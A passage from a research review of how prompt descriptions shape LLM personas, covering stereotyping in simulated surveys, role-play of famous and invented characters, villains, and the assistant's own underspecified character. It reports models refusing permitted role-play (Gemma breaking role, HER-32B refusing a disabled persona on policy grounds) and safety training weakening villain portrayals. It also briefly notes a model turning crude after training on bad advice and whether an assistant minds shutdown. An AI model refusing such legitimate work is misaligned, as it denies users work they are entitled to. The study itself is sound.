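MetaPersona, the method Ye and colleagues propose, also relies on relevance, but in a way that favours a different explanation. It searches published research for three traits that predict the attitude in question, such as a habit of careful reasoning when the task is spotting fake news. It then draws values for those traits at random, with probabilities that depend on the respondent's demographics. MetaPersona had the lowest error of the four methods on the headline task in all three models, but its results were mixed on attitudes to income redistribution.

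The method has no information about the respondent beyond the demographics, so the sampled traits must help by correcting how the model uses the demographics. For GPT-5.2, the average simulated score on the main task was off by 0.248 with demographics alone and by 0.118 with the sampled traits, so much of the gain came from moving the whole simulated population closer to the real average. Poor default assumptions by the model explain that error better than a lack of detail about each person.

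Most of the remaining conflict arises because the researchers measured different things. Yao's personas could become both less varied and more accurate if the thin versions had been caricatures. The internal distances that Bhattacharyya and colleagues measured could shrink while the answers improved. Backstories reduced Llama's error for every group without reducing the gap between groups. None of these results contradicts Park and colleagues' finding that an interview makes a simulation less stereotyped. Of the three properties, stereotyping is the only one that Park and colleagues and Ye and colleagues tried to measure separately from accuracy.

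More detail doesn't always help. On two surveys, Mixtral did worse with matched backstories than with a plain biography, and interviews widened the accuracy gap between racial groups. Interview details may be more relevant for some groups than for others if the interview guide better covers the experiences that matter to them, but nobody has tested this.

### Separating length from content

A longer description usually differs from a shorter one in several ways, so most of these experiments can't isolate the effect of length. A few partial tests suggest length has little effect. When Park and colleagues deleted a random 80% of each interview, accuracy fell only from 69.4% to 67.1%, so the shortened interviews kept about three-quarters of the gain over labels. When they replaced the interviews with bullet-point summaries, accuracy was 68.7%. Bhattacharyya and colleagues kept a persona's attributes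 fixed and varied the description from 12 to 2,050 tokens. Neither the distances between personas nor the accuracy of their predictions rose or fell steadily with length.

However, deleting most of an interview also deletes facts, and none of these tests measured whether group labels had more or less influence on the answers as the length changed. A cleaner experiment would start with interviews of about 1,000 people and a separate survey. Independent readers would first mark which interview passages bear on each survey question, as in Tetlock and Boettger's dilution experiment. The model would then answer as each person from seven descriptions, all of which include the same labels. For Ray, they would be:

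| Description | Length | What it adds to the labels |
|---|---|---|
| Labels | 40 words | Nothing |
| Padded labels | 1,500 words | The same facts, restated at length |
| Another man's interview, irrelevant passages | 1,500 words | Real detail about a different person with Ray's labels |
| Ray's interview, irrelevant passages | 1,500 words | Real detail about Ray that doesn't bear on the questions |
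| Ray's interview, relevant passages | 1,500 words | Real detail about Ray that does bear on them |
| Summary of the relevant passages | 150 words | The same relevant facts at a tenth of the length |
| Invented life story | 1,500 words | Detail that a model wrote from the labels |

For each description, the researchers would measure how often the model gives the person's real answer, how much the answers vary within each group, and how much of the variation the labels explain in the model's answers compared with the real ones. With 1,000 people in seven political categories, the labels would explain only about 0.6% of the variation by chance, so even modest exaggeration should be visible.

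If missing detail is the cause, the relevant passages and their short summary should work about equally well, and padding the labels should have no effect. If any extra text dilutes a stereotype, another man's irrelevant passages should weaken the influence of Ray's labels without making the answers more accurate. If the model treats labels as instructions, padding could strengthen a stereotype by repeating those instructions many times. To test that explanation properly, the researchers would also need to run every description except the first two without the labels. An irrelevant passage might also become a theme of its own, as the added sentence about soccer partly did in the simulated social network. In that case, answers about taxes would mention accordions.

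Running everything on both a base model and its chat version would show how much the defaults from post-training contribute, especially in the invented life stories. The interviews would be the most expensive part. Park and colleagues haven't released their transcripts, so a new sample would have to be interviewed. They paid each participant $60 for the interview and the first round of surveys and experiments. At that rate, payments alone would cost about $60,000 for 1,000 people.

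## Whether the form of a description matters when its content is similar

If stereotypes come from missing detail, rewriting the same facts in another form should make little difference. The form should matter more if a model treats labels as instructions, because "You are a Republican" reads like an order, while an interview answer in which a man names his party does not.

### The same label in different prompts

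*The Prompt Makes the Person(a)* tests this most directly. The researchers gave personas from 15 combinations of race and gender to five open-weight chat models, all much weaker than the strongest models of late 2026. They assigned each persona by direct instruction ("You are a Hispanic woman"), in the third person ("Think of a Hispanic woman"), or through a short interview in which the persona has already answered questions about race and gender. They signalled the group with a plain label, with a label attached to its category ("a person of race/ethnicity 'Hispanic' and gender 'female'"), or with only a title and surname, such as "Ms. Garcia".

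The models wrote self-descriptions and social media bios, 100 for each prompt. The researchers then counted each group's distinctive words with the method from *Marked Personas* and used a regression to estimate how much each prompt change altered the count. The table's second column gives the regression's prediction for a Hispanic man's self-descriptions under a direct instruction with a plain label. The other columns give the average change across all groups and both kinds of text.

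| Model | Distinctive words, plain label | Change with category label | Change with interview | Change with name |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 32.1 | −6.3 | −11.6 | −14.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 13.1 | −2.1 | −6.1 | −6.2 |
| OLMo 2 32B | 14.0 | −4.3 | −3.7 | −5.6 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 8.1 | −2.9 | −3.5 | −4.5 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 45.1 | −5.1 | −15.3 | −18.9 |

The category label and the interview reduced the count in every model, even though they can contain exactly the same facts as the plain label, so missing detail doesn't explain the reduction. The researchers also checked for specific stereotypes, such as "resilience" in Black personas' self-descriptions. Interviews and names made these less common in all five models.

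The wording of a prompt can strongly affect which language a model writes in. All the prompts were in English, but OLMo 2 32B wrote 72.2% of its Hispanic personas' self-descriptions in another language when given a direct instruction and a plain label. That share fell to 6.2% with the category label and to zero in the interview. For Llama 3.1 8B, it rose slightly, from 8.3% with the direct instruction to 12.6% in the interview.

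Part of the improvement in Gemma may be an artefact. In the interview format, it often refused the role or answered as an AI, and in some combinations it did so every time. The researchers excluded those texts, and with fewer texts left, fewer words can reach statistical significance. But Llama 3.3 70B and the two OLMo models broke role in at most 2.4% of their texts, and their counts of significant words fell too.

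The format affected opinions much less than self-descriptions. When the personas answered 100 questions from Pew surveys, the interview format reduced the Wasserstein distance between simulated and real answers in four of the five models, but only by 0.006 to 0.019. Typical distances were about 0.12 to 0.28. Using names reduced the distance in only one model. For most groups and prompts, Llama 3.3 70B and Gemma did no better than random answers, whatever the format. A prompt that makes self-descriptions less stereotyped therefore won't necessarily make a simulated poll much more accurate.

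### Names carry less information than labels

Names reduced the number of distinctive words most, but they are a poor test of form because they also change the content. A surname only suggests someone's race, and the models' descriptions sometimes didn't reflect the intended identity. For example, one model described a Mr. Jeanbaptiste, whose surname was meant to signal a Black American, as a history enthusiast from Paris.

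*Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues, 2026) shows how weak such clues can be. The researchers gave GPT-5.2 and two small open-weight models requests for medical, legal and salary advice, along with a signal of the user's race, and asked the models to infer it. When the prompt stated that the user was Black, GPT-5.2 inferred this 99.3% of the time. With first names strongly associated with Black Americans, it did so 8.6% to 35.6% of the time, depending on the list of names. The range for Llama 3.1 8B with these names was 4.7% to 11.2%.

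If a model doesn't infer that a persona is Black, it is unlikely to apply stereotypes about Black people. The problem is probably smaller for surnames such as Garcia or Nguyen, which indicate ethnicity much more reliably than most first names do.

Tonneau and colleagues studied models that were advising users, not speaking as them, but their results also show that wording can affect answers independently of the group. When they rewrote some requests in African American English, OLMo 2 7B never inferred that the user was Black, yet its answers changed more than any other model's. In general, two prompts that signalled different races in the same way changed the answers more similarly (correlation of about 0.98) than two prompts that signalled the same race in different ways (about 0.66).

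*One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results* (Weeber, Neplenbroek and colleagues, 2026) compared six ways of signalling a user's age, gender or race to seven models. Very explicit signals produced larger differences between groups than names or past conversations did. This may be because a label acts as an instruction or, more simply, because explicit signals left less doubt about the user's group.

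Even so, Wang and colleagues found that replacing the label "Black person" with a name such as Darnell Pierre often improved models' portrayals, bringing their answers closer to how Black people portray themselves and further from outsiders' imitations. Llama 2's portrayals of Black men were an exception, and names helped less for White personas. The researchers suggest that online text more often includes its author's name than a statement of their race. A model could therefore have learned more about how someone writes from a name than from a racial label, even if the name is a weaker sign of which group they belong to.

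### A profile or a conversation

Zhong and colleagues compared a list of labels with a conversation. They took 1,000 people from the World Values Survey and had seven models answer 55 of its questions under three conditions. In the first, the model had no information about the person. In the second, it had a profile of labels such as age, education, occupation and continent. In the third, it had a conversation in which a user with that profile asked a chatbot for advice on careers or investments.

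Their main measure is based on the centre of each demographic group, which is the group's median answer to every question. If c is the centre, h the person's real answers and m the model's answers, the model has pulled the person towards the group when

distance(m, c) < distance(h, c)

This was true for about 50% of people when the researchers replaced the model with another real member of the group. The table also gives the average correlation between the model's answers and the person's.

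| Model | Pulled to centre, profile | Pulled to centre, conversation | Correlation, no information | Correlation, profile | Correlation, conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 80.8% | 32.4% | 0.584 | 0.613 | 0.557 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 83.2% | 71.7% | 0.558 | 0.617 | 0.599 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 79.8% | 40.0% | 0.547 | 0.606 | 0.532 |
| QwQ-32B | 66.9% | 52.4% | 0.400 | 0.614 | 0.581 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 69.4% | 46.7% | 0.599 | 0.550 | 0.585 |
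| Llama-3.1-70B | 55.3% | 43.8% | 0.336 | 0.605 | 0.540 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 28.0% | 19.5% | 0.510 | 0.494 | 0.493 |

Replacing the profile with a conversation weakened the pull toward a group prototype in every model, though much less in Qwen2.5-72B than in GPT-5.1. Zhong and colleagues conclude that a compact label triggers the prototype, and that spreading the same information over a conversation partly suppresses it.

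But a model's answer can move away from the group's centre without moving towards the person. If bus drivers' median answer to a question is 5 on a scale from 1 to 10, and Ray answers 8, then a model that answers 2 for Ray is further from his answer than the median is. For four of the seven models, including GPT-5.1, the conversation produced a worse match to the person than no information.

| Model's answer | Distance from the drivers' centre | Distance from Ray | Pulled to the centre? |
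|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 3 | Yes |
| 7 | 2 | 1 | Yes |
| 1 | 4 | 7 | No |

The answer of 7 is a good guess about Ray but still counts as pulling him towards the group, while the answer of 1 is the worst of the three and doesn't count. A model that always gave its best guess from the labels would score close to 100%, and one that answered at random could score very low, which may be what happened with Llama-3.1-8B. GPT-5.1's 80.8% could therefore result from missing detail alone. On a separate measure, the differences between groups in GPT-5.1's answers under the profile were slightly smaller than the real ones, so it pulled people towards their groups without exaggerating how much the groups differ.

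The profiles and conversations also differed in more than form. GPT-5 wrote the user's side of each conversation from the profile and invented all the extra material. Such material can move a model away from the typical answer, but it contains no real information about the person's values. The model was also told to act as a chatbot giving personalised responses when it had the profile, but to adopt the user's perspective after the conversation.

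A further experiment separates some of these changes. Zhong and colleagues cut the career conversations short for 200 people and measured the pull again.

| Model | Profile | One turn | Three turns | Five turns (complete) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 81.3% | 85.1% | 80.5% | 23.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 78.7% | 61.6% | 56.8% | 36.6% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 83.9% | 77.3% | 73.7% | 72.9% |

The user's first turn contained 71% of the demographic words in the whole conversation. For GPT-5.1, putting that information into a conversation turn and changing the instructions did not reduce the pull, which fell only when the conversation was complete. This suggests that the added content, or something about finished conversations, mattered more than the form. DeepSeek-V3's pull fell after a single turn, so form may have mattered more for that model.

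Zhong and colleagues also tested four of the models on 80 real conversations between people and chatbots. All four gave answers further from the group's centre when given the conversation than when given the profile, though for Llama-3.1-70B the difference could be due to chance. The effect therefore isn't limited to conversations written by GPT-5. But the test again measured distance from the centre, so it doesn't show that the answers came closer to those of the real users.

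Zhong and colleagues also added statements based on a person's real survey answers to the profile, such as that the user is sceptical of government. GPT-5.1's pull towards the group rose from 81.4% to 93.3%. They suspect that such statements act as further group labels. The rise may also reflect more accurate answers, since an answer between the group's centre and the person's real answer counts as a pull towards the group.

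### Deleting partisan statements

Michailidis and colleagues did the opposite and removed information from their personas of US voters. The personas originally included lists of loved and hated people and organisations, a party identity and a 2020 vote, which the researchers deleted one after another. Even the shortest version kept the person's demographics, interests and most important political problems, along with a statement of ideology such as "You consider yourself slightly liberal."

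Before interacting, each persona rated both parties from 0 to 100, judged their members' character and said whom it would follow. Then 500 personas used a simulated Twitter, where they could share news, repost messages and follow their authors. The main results come from GPT-4o-mini.

| Version of the persona | Gap between ratings of own and other party | Views of the other party's members | Following across party lines |
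|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 15 points above the survey | Almost uniformly negative | Almost none |
| Without love and hate lists | Matches the survey | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| Also without party identity | Below the survey | Less negative | Republicans approach a real rate |
| Also without past vote | Further below the survey | Less negative | Democrats approach it too |

The real rate in the last column, 21.5%, is the proportion of follows among US state legislators on Twitter that crossed party lines. Deleting statements of party identity changed the network most. Deleting them only from the public biographies that personas saw when deciding whom to follow had little effect, so the segregation came mainly from each persona's own description.

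Deleting the party should make the network more mixed with any model, even if the full descriptions worked perfectly, because a simulated voter who doesn't know their own party can't easily avoid the other one. The better evidence that the model treats labels as instructions is that the full personas were more divided than real people. The almost complete lack of cross-party follows is also harder to defend because legislators are likely to be more partisan than ordinary voters.

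The ratings are even stronger evidence that missing detail doesn't explain the error. The love and hate lists came from respondents' own ratings, so some personas' prompts nearly gave the answer to the question. Yet deleting the lists brought the gap between party averages into line with the survey. The comparison covers only party averages, though, and individual ratings may have become less accurate.

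No version matched every benchmark because the statements affected different outcomes. The love and hate lists mainly affected the ratings, while party identity affected judgements of character and decisions about whom to follow. When the researchers had deleted enough statements to bring Democrats' follow rate close to the real one, the ratings gap was too small. Deletion is also a crude correction, because if a model gives a person's party too much weight, removing the party from the description reduces that weight to zero. The correct weight is somewhere in between and probably depends on the decision.

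The benchmarks describe different populations. Besides the state legislators, the researchers used a study of Twitter users who followed politicians during the 2012 election, in which 33% of liberals followed conservatives and 20% of conservatives followed liberals. With all three kinds of statement deleted, 46.0% of Democratic personas and 22.4% of Republican personas answered that they would follow someone from the other party. Only the Republican figure is close to the Twitter study's, but even a perfect simulation of the 2020 electorate might not match either of that study's figures.

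The added soccer statements did not change the political division in any version, although a dilution effect like the one some psychologists have reported in people should have reduced it. Michailidis and colleagues cite another 2026 study in which rewriting prose personas as bullet points, or the reverse, changed cooperation rates by up to 76 percentage points.

### Views that don't fit the group

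Descriptions that state an unusual view offer another test of missing detail, because they give the model the relevant fact. Liu, Diab and Fried (2024), in *Evaluating Large Language Model Biases in Persona-Steered Generation*, combined a group label with an opinion, such as a political liberal who supports more military spending. They used Pew surveys to find opinions that are much more common in one group than in its counterpart, and gave each opinion to personas from both groups. Among Americans who call themselves liberal or conservative, 44.5% hold at least one of the ten beliefs most strongly associated with the other side.

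Seven models, including GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 70B, wrote 50 statements for each prompt. GPT-4 then judged whether each statement supported the assigned opinion or the opposite one, and its judgements closely matched people's. The figures below are averages across the seven models, all of which are now old.

| Topic | Opinion with no group label | Opinion typical of the group | Opinion unusual for the group |
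|---|---|---|---|
| Politics | 91.6% | 92.5% | 75.9% |
| Race | 89.3% | 89.1% | 81.2% |
| Gender | 83.8% | 82.8% | 78.1% |

Across the three topics, the models supported unusual opinions 9.7 percentage points less often than typical ones. The first column shows that the models supported these unusual opinions about as often when the group was missing as when it fitted, so adding a true but unexpected label made the personas less faithful to their stated views. GPT-3.5 supported its assigned political opinion 100% of the time with no label and 83.5% of the time with an unexpected one, but it showed almost no such effect for race or gender.

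The task may have encouraged this. Liu and colleagues wanted statements that the persona would agree with but others wouldn't. A model asked what sets a liberal apart has some reason to write a typically liberal statement, even if the particular liberal described would disagree with it. A plain question about military spending would be a fairer test.

When the models did support the unusual opinion, their statements were less caricatured than those for typical personas, scoring 0.114 compared with 0.146 on a measure of exaggeration adapted from *CoMPosT*. The statements were also slightly less varied. An unexpected detail can therefore weaken the caricature when a model follows it, but in other answers the model gives the group's usual view instead.

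Newer small models also predict real people's mixtures of views poorly. *Faithful Persona Steering under Incongruity via Dual-Stream Refinement* (Chu, Pong and colleagues, 2026) tested Llama 3.1 8B and two models of similar size on Pew respondents, many of whom held opinions unusual for their backgrounds. Given only a written description, the models chose the respondent's real answer 27% to 29% of the time. All three scored exactly 13.8% on politics, which suggests they gave the same answers whoever the persona was.

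Chu and colleagues then trained small additions to each model on respondents' real answers and let the persona develop over several questions. Accuracy rose to between 38% and 41%. The method adds both training and information about the individual, so the gain doesn't show which of the two the models had lacked. The main results also combine typical and unusual answers, so they don't show how much of the gain came from people who didn't fit their group.

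Xiao and colleagues report that HER-32B, a model trained for role-play, sometimes refused to introduce a persona with an intellectual disability, citing policies against stereotyping vulnerable groups. Adding detail to the persona description might not prevent these refusals, since they come from the model's training.

### What missing detail cannot explain

Missing detail could still explain much of the pull towards the group in Zhong and colleagues' profiles. But it can't explain three other results, where the model had the relevant information and used it badly: the same label produced different self-descriptions in an interview, deleting people's stated feelings about the parties corrected the average ratings, and a label weakened an opinion that the prompt had stated outright.

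Reporting bias could also explain the interview result, so the result doesn't prove that models take labels as instructions. "You are a Hispanic woman" resembles the opening of a text about being Hispanic. Interviewers ask everyone the same questions, so an answer that states a person's ethnicity is weaker evidence that it matters to them. A model that had learned this difference would write fewer stereotypes in the interview without treating anything as an instruction.

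Testing a base model could help separate the two explanations, because base models are not trained to follow instructions. If direct statements still produced more stereotypes than interviews, the cause would more likely be the kind of text that each form resembles. *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)* tested only chat models, so it does not settle which explanation is right.

Reporting bias explains the case of the liberal who supports military spending less well, because the description states that view, however rarely writers describe such a person. Kunda and Thagard's network model of how people form impressions is a closer analogy, because a strong label in it can outweigh a clear fact. The description can similarly be treated as two instructions, "be a liberal" and "support military spending". The model has to combine them but sometimes follows only the first.

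## Well-known and invented characters in role-play

Unlike survey personas, characters in games and stories don't stand for a group, so a model can fill the gaps in their descriptions from other fiction. The details it adds may be tropes, such as the detective who drinks.

"You are Batman" may be enough for a model to play the character. Pretraining text includes decades of plot summaries, scripts and arguments about Batman, so the name alone puts nearly all the probability on one character. "You are Odile Banks, who fights crime in a mask" is longer but gives the model much less information. Her author may imagine a cheerful dentist who is afraid of heights, but the prompt says only that she is a masked vigilante, so the model may well give her Batman's traits, such as murdered parents and a fondness for rooftops.

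Some role-play prompts rely on the model already knowing a famous character. One in *Character-LLM* (2023) asks for answers in the manner of Hermione Granger and adds "You must know all of the knowledge of Hermione Granger", but doesn't say what she is like. *Mitigating Hallucination in Fictional Character Role-Play* (2024) reports that methods which depend on a model's own knowledge do poorly with less popular characters. These methods can also give a famous character knowledge she shouldn't have yet, such as letting an eleven-year-old Hermione know how the series ends.

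### Hiding a famous name

*Rethinking Role-Playing Evaluation* (Peng and Chen, 2026) tested the effect of characters' names by replacing them with a placeholder while keeping the profiles. A scoring model rated how well the answers fitted the character, from 1 to 5, on a Chinese benchmark with 77 characters. Without names, GPT-4o's average fell from 2.884 to 2.792 and Gemini 2.0 Flash's from 3.251 to 3.229, while Llama 3.1 405B's barely changed (2.907 to 2.913). Only GPT-4o's drop was statistically significant.

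The drops may be small because Peng and Chen left the other characters' names in the prompts, which could have revealed who the anonymised character was. On a second benchmark, a model playing an anonymised Draco Malfoy still called Potter a "mudblood-loving Gryffindor", so it had probably recognised the series.

In *ACTOR*, Gao, Ju and colleagues (2026) also hid book titles. They took characters' actions from 143 literary works and used AI to write three alternatives to each that were plausible in the scene but out of character. Given a profile, the character's past and the current scene, Qwen3-32B picked the real action on 78.3% of 17,560 questions, where guessing would get 25%. Even with all this information, every model did better when it was also given the title and names, by 0.5 to 1.8 points for three models that the researchers had trained on this task and by more for the others.

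One of the anonymous characters is recognisably Scrooge after his change of heart, pretending to be stern with a clerk who has arrived late. Although the prompt described his reform and recent generosity, Qwen 2.5 7B had him punish the clerk and refuse to help the clerk's family. The stock figure of the miser overrode the facts in the prompt, much as the liberal persona's label weakened its stated support for military spending.

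### Famous and invented characters compared

Jun, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying and Mitigating Bottlenecks in Role-Playing Agents*, made the most careful comparison. They wrote profiles of 109 characters from well-known films and series and 102 invented ones. All the profiles had the same 28 fields, and they averaged about 620 words for the well-known characters and 550 for the invented ones. Five open-weight models, including Qwen3-235B and DeepSeek-V3.2, then played the characters in interviews and in scenes with two other characters.

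Whether a character was famous made almost no difference to the scores. In the interviews, famous characters scored at most 0.07 points higher out of 5. In the scenes, invented characters scored higher with every model, though only DeepSeek-V3.2's difference (42.6 against 38.1) was statistically significant. Swapping names and other personal details between famous and invented profiles also changed little. Jun and colleagues caution that this may not hold for sparser profiles.

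*FURINA* (Wu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) reached the opposite conclusion. It scored each model's replies against GPT-4.1's, on a scale where a model that always tied would get about 17 and one that was always much better would get 100. Some of the English results are below.

| Model | Established characters | Invented characters | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 25.3 | 24.1 | 1.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | 13.5 | 13.4 | 0.0 |
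| Qwen3-8B, with reasoning | 17.0 | 10.5 | 6.5 |
| Qwen3-235B | 24.4 | 20.9 | 3.5 |
| Qwen3-235B, with reasoning | 37.6 | 25.1 | 12.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 45.5 | 26.4 | 19.0 |
| o3 | 49.9 | 37.4 | 12.6 |

Wu and colleagues suggest that reasoning models draw on prior knowledge of a character at the expense of information in the prompt. But each column covers only five characters, so one unusually easy or difficult character could account for much of a gap. GPT-4.1 may also have played the invented characters relatively well, which would lower every other model's score on them. But that effect wouldn't explain why the gap grows when the same Qwen model uses reasoning.

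The results of Jun and colleagues deserve more weight on whether fame matters once the profile is full, because they used ten times as many characters and matched the profiles. However, their invented characters came from stories written by a model and may have been stock types. A model could play a stock type faithfully using only details it would have guessed anyway. None of these experiments gives famous and invented characters equally thin descriptions, so the Batman argument remains plausible but untested in its simplest form.

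### When the story leaves the character open

In a very short story by Franz Kafka, a man hurrying to the station asks a policeman the way. The policeman tells him to give it up and turns his back. In *Echoes in AI*, Xu, Jojic and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4 the story up to that answer and collected 100 endings. None resembled Kafka's. The policeman says to take the second left in 50 of them and the second right in 18, and 16 mention a bakery.

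The prompt includes almost nothing about the policeman except that he smiled, and GPT-4 made him helpful. It could have based him on the friendly constable of children's books, or given him the assistant's default character. "Second left" looks more like an arbitrary invention, although it appears in half of the endings.

To measure such repetition, Xu and colleagues cut stories into short segments and had a model write 20 new continuations from each earlier point. If a share p of those continuations contains a similar event, the segment scores

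originality = −ln p

averaged over the earlier points, with more weight on the earliest. An event in half of the continuations scores 0.7, while events that appear in none score 13.8. Across 100 prompts from an online writing forum and summaries of television episodes, stories by people scored much higher than those by GPT-4 or Llama 3 70B. The models also repeated each other. Scoring Llama's stories against GPT-4's continuations raised their originality by only 0.6 to 1.6 points, when the gap between Llama's stories and people's was more than 6.

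The comparison with people is not entirely fair, because it measures how rarely a model reproduces a human plot without testing how often people repeat one another. If a hundred people had been asked to finish Kafka's story, many of them might also have sent the man left. The finding that models repeat themselves and each other doesn't depend on this comparison. Both models are now old, and the measure covers only plot events, excluding characters' names by design.

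### Villains who shout

Villains test whether a model can play a character unlike its default when the prompt describes that character plainly. Yi, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Too Good to be Bad*, gave 18 model versions a profile, a list of traits and a scene for each of 800 fictional characters. A judge model deducted 1 to 5 points for each lapse from the character, and the score was

score = 5 − 0.5D − 0.1M + 0.15T

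where D is the total deducted, M the largest single deduction and T the number of turns the character speaks.

| Type of character | Average score |
|---|---|
| Moral paragons | 3.21 |
| Flawed but good | 3.14 |
| Egoists | 2.71 |
| Villains | 2.62 |

If the dialogues were equally long, villains would lose about one more point than paragons. Most of the drop in score comes between flawed heroes and egoists, so selfishness seems to cause more difficulty than outright malice.

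In one scene, Maeve, a manipulative fairy queen, tries to talk her way into the tower of Erawan, a paranoid king. Claude Opus 4.1 wrote it as a shouting match in which Maeve insults Erawan and he shoves her. GLM-4.6, which ranked first for villains, wrote a tense exchange of hints and provocations. Claude's version resembles the crude villain that GPT-4o became after training on bad advice.

Yi and colleagues blame safety training, which discourages deceit and manipulation, and point out that Claude Opus 4.1 ranked only 16th. They didn't compare any model before and after such training, and parts of their data fit the explanation poorly. Among the ten most common traits, loyalty had the highest average penalty at every moral level. For villains, its average penalty was 3.74, compared with 3.39 for manipulativeness and 3.33 for cruelty.

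Missing detail could also contribute. The profile describes Maeve as manipulative but doesn't include a scheme, so the model has to invent one that might fool a paranoid king, which takes more planning than writing an insult.

Jun and colleagues separate these causes better. Their moral and immoral characters had similarly detailed profiles, averaging 609 and 570 words, and all five models played the immoral ones worse, by 5.9 to 9.2 points in the group scenes. The models did worst with characters who had immoral goals and values, while traits such as extraversion made little difference.

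They also rewrote profiles to reverse a character's morality. Making good characters bad lowered Qwen3-235B's score by 22.2 points, but making bad characters good raised it by only 3.5. Rewriting may itself damage a profile. If it lowers the score by the same amount in both directions, morality accounts for about 12.8 points and the rewriting for 9.4.

The most direct evidence about training comes from two versions of OLMo 3.1 32B. The earlier version was trained to imitate sample answers, and the later one was also trained on pairs of answers in which one was preferred. The table gives their scores for fidelity to the character.

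| Version | Moral characters | Immoral characters |
|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 15.9 | 13.4 |
| After preference training | 16.7 | 7.0 |

The profiles didn't change, so missing detail can't explain why fidelity to the immoral characters fell by almost half. The judge, GPT-4o, probably wasn't just biased against villains, since it had scored the two groups similarly before. But preference training covers much more than safety, so a general preference for pleasant answers could have caused the drop. On the overall score, which includes how human the characters seem and the quality of the story, the gap grew from 4.5 points to 7.6. Earlier post-training may have caused the initial gap, or schemers may be harder to write, but we can't tell without a base model in the comparison.

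### Long character files

If a model gets an invented character wrong because the description is thin, a much longer file should help, provided the model uses it. In *CHRONODOSSIER*, Sturgill and Choi (2026) had seven models write files of 1,000 to 10,000 words about 311 invented people whose jobs and routines change over the years. They then tested how well models could answer questions from 32 of the files.

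With the whole file in the prompt, GPT-5.1 passed 92.1% of 520 questions and Claude Sonnet 4.6 passed 88.7%. When a search system supplied three short excerpts instead, the figures fell to 83.5% and 84.0%. The search usually found the right section, but in the longest files the excerpt contained only about 8% of it. Supplying whole sections fixed 29 of the 32 GPT-5.1 failures that the researchers had traced to truncated excerpts.

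The models had more trouble with 17 questions that assumed something untrue about the character's past or job. Sonnet passed only 59% of them even with the full file, and GPT-5.1 passed 82%. For example, if a user tells Ray, the bus driver from Toledo, that he used to be a paramedic, the model might accept this and invent stories about working on an ambulance.

Models find it easier to recall facts about a character than to work out what the character would do. *HEART-Bench* (Peng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives each of 11 invented characters 1,000 written memories and puts them in 64 situations. The model chooses a character's response from four options, and the wrong ones are what other characters would do in the same situation. In one item, the character files the same complaint in all four options, and the right option for a reserved, polite character is a concise complaint prepared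 alone. These are the results for Gemini 3.8 Flash, the most accurate of the 16 models tested and more recent than most models tested in this field.

| What the model knew about the character | Correct |
|---|---|
| Occupation | 25.9% |
| Occupation and 30 retrieved memories | 64.9% |
| Occupation and a personality profile | 73.0% |
| Occupation, profile and memories | 77.7% |

Random guessing would score 25%, so an occupation alone didn't help, even though the researchers had usually chosen occupations to suit the personalities. Of all these experiments, the occupation-only test comes closest to testing a one-line description of an original character. The profile did better than the memories partly because experts had used it to decide the right answers.

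Models do use the memories as evidence about a particular person. Averaged over all 16 models on a subset of questions, accuracy was 42.6% with the character's own relevant memories, 37.1% with memories retrieved for a different situation, and 23.5% with another character's memories that suited the situation. But people given the same memories made better use of them, answering 80.8% of 150 questions correctly, compared with 64.0% for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

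Neither test shows whether a long file keeps a model from writing tropes. A model given 10,000 words about Ray might answer every question about his accordions correctly, but still write a trope when asked for a scene from his night shift, such as Ray persuading a runaway teenager on the last bus to phone home. *HEART-Bench* wouldn't catch this because the model only chooses among existing responses. Sturgill and Choi mostly score whether answers agree with the file, and they make no claim about human realism.

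The files may also contain tropes, which a model that recalled the files perfectly would reproduce. Sturgill and Choi found that their files on invented people were more similar in meaning than comparable Wikipedia biographies, although the files' shared format may explain some of this.

A better test would be to have a model write the same open scene a hundred times from one long file, then count the repeated events as Xu and colleagues did. Human writers would need to work from the same file for comparison. The count should leave out events that the file makes likely, such as Ray drinking coffee.

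## The AI assistant's character and the AIs of fiction

An AI assistant is also an invented character, and developers at first described it very briefly. Marks and colleagues recall a method from 2021, in which researchers gave a base model fourteen sample conversations with a helpful assistant and had it continue a new one. Developers then trained models to make the assistant "helpful, honest and harmless", often shortened to HHH. Those three words describe the assistant about as thinly as "masked vigilante" describes Odile Banks.

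### Three adjectives

The blogger nostalgebraist (2025), in *the void*, argues that this formula left most of the character undefined, including what the assistant enjoys, whether it minds being switched off, and what it does when its user and its developer want different things. A model predicting a nurse's next sentence can learn from millions of real nurses, but the text available in 2021 contained no examples of capable AI assistants, only people's ideas of them, many from science fiction.

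In a reply to readers of *the void*, nostalgebraist traces most, and perhaps all, of the noticeable qualities of today's assistants to choices people made early on, perhaps without much thought, and to models' attempts to fill in what nobody specified. People also wrote about these assistants online, and the next models learned from that writing, so an accident in one model's character could become part of the description of its successors.

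As a remedy, nostalgebraist favours a much richer description. Anthropic already trains Claude on a constitution, a long document about the character's values and how it should behave. In nostalgebraist's view, this kind of character writing should replace separate training for a few narrow traits, because a well-written character would naturally be helpful and its refusals would be easier to predict. Assadi proposes something similar and compares the work to writing a season of a prestige television series.

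The commenter Richard Ngo points out that people also start with identities that leave much of their behavior undefined. A child may want to be polite before knowing what politeness involves, and learn that over the years. Another commenter, Chris Leong, thinks the gap in the assistant's definition has shrunk because developers now write detailed specifications. Both points seem right, but the main question is still what a model uses to fill the remaining gap. Parents and playmates can correct a child's wrong idea of politeness, but a model's first ideas about AI assistants came from text written before any existed.

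### Claude's tastes and Grok's outburst

Assadi looked for these additions by asking Claude about its tastes. Its favourite musicians included Radiohead and Miles Davis, its dream cities included Kyoto and Amsterdam, and its favourite books included *Gödel, Escher, Bach* and *The Remains of the Day*. Its preferred car was a Subaru Outback. The answers varied a lot between attempts, but Assadi found their general flavour consistent.

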